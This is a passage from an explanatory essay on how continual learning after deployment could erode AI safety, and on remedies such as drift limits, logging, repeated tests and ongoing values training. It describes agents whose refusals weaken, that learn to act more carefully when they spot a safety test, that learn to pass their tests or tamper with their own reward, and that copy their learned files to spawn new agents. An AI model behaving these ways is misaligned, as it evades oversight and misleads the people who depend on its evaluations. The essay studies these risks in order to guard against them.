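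However, reading an agent's notes does not always show how they will affect its behavior. The coding agent's notes were ordinary advice about fixing software, and a supervisor would probably have approved them, yet they cut its refusals by 45 points. People would have to test the notes' effect on the agent as well as read them. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) begins to address this by scoring edits to an agent's skill files (written instructions for particular jobs) for any increase in the agent's tendency to seek data. The work covers only that trait and 63 public skill files, and it warns that an attacker might write edits that evade the scoring.

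Text is riskier in one respect, because if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, it can copy them and start new agents with the same character without stealing any weights. The essay still presents unreadable shared memories as the greater concern, because people might not notice what was spreading through them.

Developers may not always choose the safer form. The essay describes it as plausible that readable updates will be enough for most office work, and expresses hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates. But its forecast is that others will release open models with such updates, which could put pressure on companies to do the same if those models were much more capable. Byrnes doubts that language models can do open-ended learning at all, but thinks that inventing whole new fields would at least require changes to the weights. If so, the agents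 with the least readable updates might be doing the hardest research, probably inside AI companies, while the public gets only occasional snapshots of them.

### Why safety tests expire

Testing a model before release is informative because people will use the same model that the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates how this could stop being true with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from its users. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they work in security, and most of them are telling the truth. CodeBot learns that an objection usually means it should go ahead, so its refusals gradually weaken for everyone, including the few who are lying. It may also learn about attacks from honest security researchers, or learn to behave more carefully when it recognises the formal wording of a safety test.

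CodeBot is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how quickly such changes would happen in a real product. The weakening of refusals is believable because, in the fine-tuning results, training on just school mathematics and medical questions was enough to cause it.

Agents that learn only through memory pose a different problem for testers, because an agent may have months of experience in which one lesson led to another. Testers can invent a memory of the same size, but inventing a believable chain of events is much harder, and doing it for every test would take a lot of work. Copies with separate memories will also become less alike over time, so testers will learn less and less about the others by testing one copy.

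The longer an agent is in use, the more chances it has to learn something bad, including a wrong goal. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 would teach it a lesson like the one about refunds. By the cleaning robot's formula, it has about a 63% chance of meeting at least one such conversation in its first 1,000. During training, by contrast, more episodes gave the developers more chances to expose a wrong goal.

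A model that keeps learning after release can also learn what its developers tried to keep out. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training text, but a user could supply the same material later, one harmless-looking piece at a time.

Companies have mostly not addressed the spread of bad motives during use in their published safety cases. Redwood Research found that only one of the reports it looked at, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos, discussed the problem. That report's overall assessment did not refer back to the discussion, and relied on the implicit assumption that the model's motives would not change during deployment.

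### Drift limits, logs and repeated tests

One proposed answer is a drift limit. Developers would measure how much the agent had changed from the version they tested, and retest it if it had changed too much. They would have to compare it with the tested version, not just the previous one. A model that changes every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year. If its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 0.05 percentage points with each version, a change almost no test would detect, the rate could fall by nearly 88 points in a year.

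Choosing the limit is also difficult. Bach and colleagues build on earlier research in which a model stays safe within a region of weight settings, called a safety basin, and abruptly becomes unsafe at its edge. A limit would have to keep the model inside the basin, but the position of the edge differs from model to model. Distance is even harder to define for agents that learn through text, since one short note may matter more than a hundred long ones.

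The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also recommends logging everything an agent learns and certifying it continuously instead of approving it once. The refund agent's log let the researchers find the conversation that had misled it, but only after they knew something was wrong. The agent would have passed a test at round 50 and failed one at round 60, so how often to test depends on how fast an agent's behavior can worsen and how much harm it can do between tests. Frequent testing also carries a risk, because an agent that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. Testing a copy and then deleting it would avoid this, at least if the tests never reach the original's memory.

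Another suggestion is to keep safe behaviour in a part of the system that does not learn. A little evidence supports a similar approach. Bach and colleagues tested a method that keeps each new task's changes separate from earlier ones, and the three models complied with harmful requests an average of 16.5%, 23.3% and 6.8% of the time, roughly half the ordinary rates or less. A method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks helped one model a lot and the other two very little. Preserving a model's old skills seems to be a partly separate problem from preserving its refusals.

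Researchers might also check inside the model whether the mechanism behind its refusals has survived the latest update. This could be quicker than asking thousands of test questions and might give an earlier warning, but the tools for tracking such mechanisms through continual changes are not yet mature.

The most direct remedy is to keep teaching the agent its values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical model that learns from each day's work and gets a short round of character training before it is used again. In the closest test so far, Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model some extra safety training after its self-training. Its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training. This was a single light attempt on a small model, and a company could train harder and more often.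 It would still have to check that each night's training made up for any weakening of the model's values during the day's work.

### Correcting values as new cases arise

Learning after release could also make agents safer. Developers who fix a model's values before release have to guess which cases it will face. If the model can keep learning, they can wait until a case arises, decide the right answer and teach it to the model. The arrival of aeroplanes similarly required a new decision about the rights of landowners and pilots. According to the essay, this kind of retraining could last longer than today's common fix of adding another line to the model's standing instructions.

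Readable memories would let supervisors see what an agent knows, in addition to what it is thinking at the moment. A commenter on the essay added that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it tells people, because that choice is harder to fake. An agent that remembers its past work could also explain its actions better, if it is honest. Current models often lose the reasoning behind an action before anyone asks about it.

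The same commenter warned that a learning agent might tamper with its own reward, a danger the essay had left out. A co-author of the essay agreed that continual learning makes this more likely, because developers might give such an agent control over its reward, or the agent might learn enough about its reward to take control of it.

It is also unclear whether a method that lets agents pick up skills quickly would work as well for values. An agent can tell that its code is bad when the code crashes, but the refund agent's bad lesson came with a high rating.
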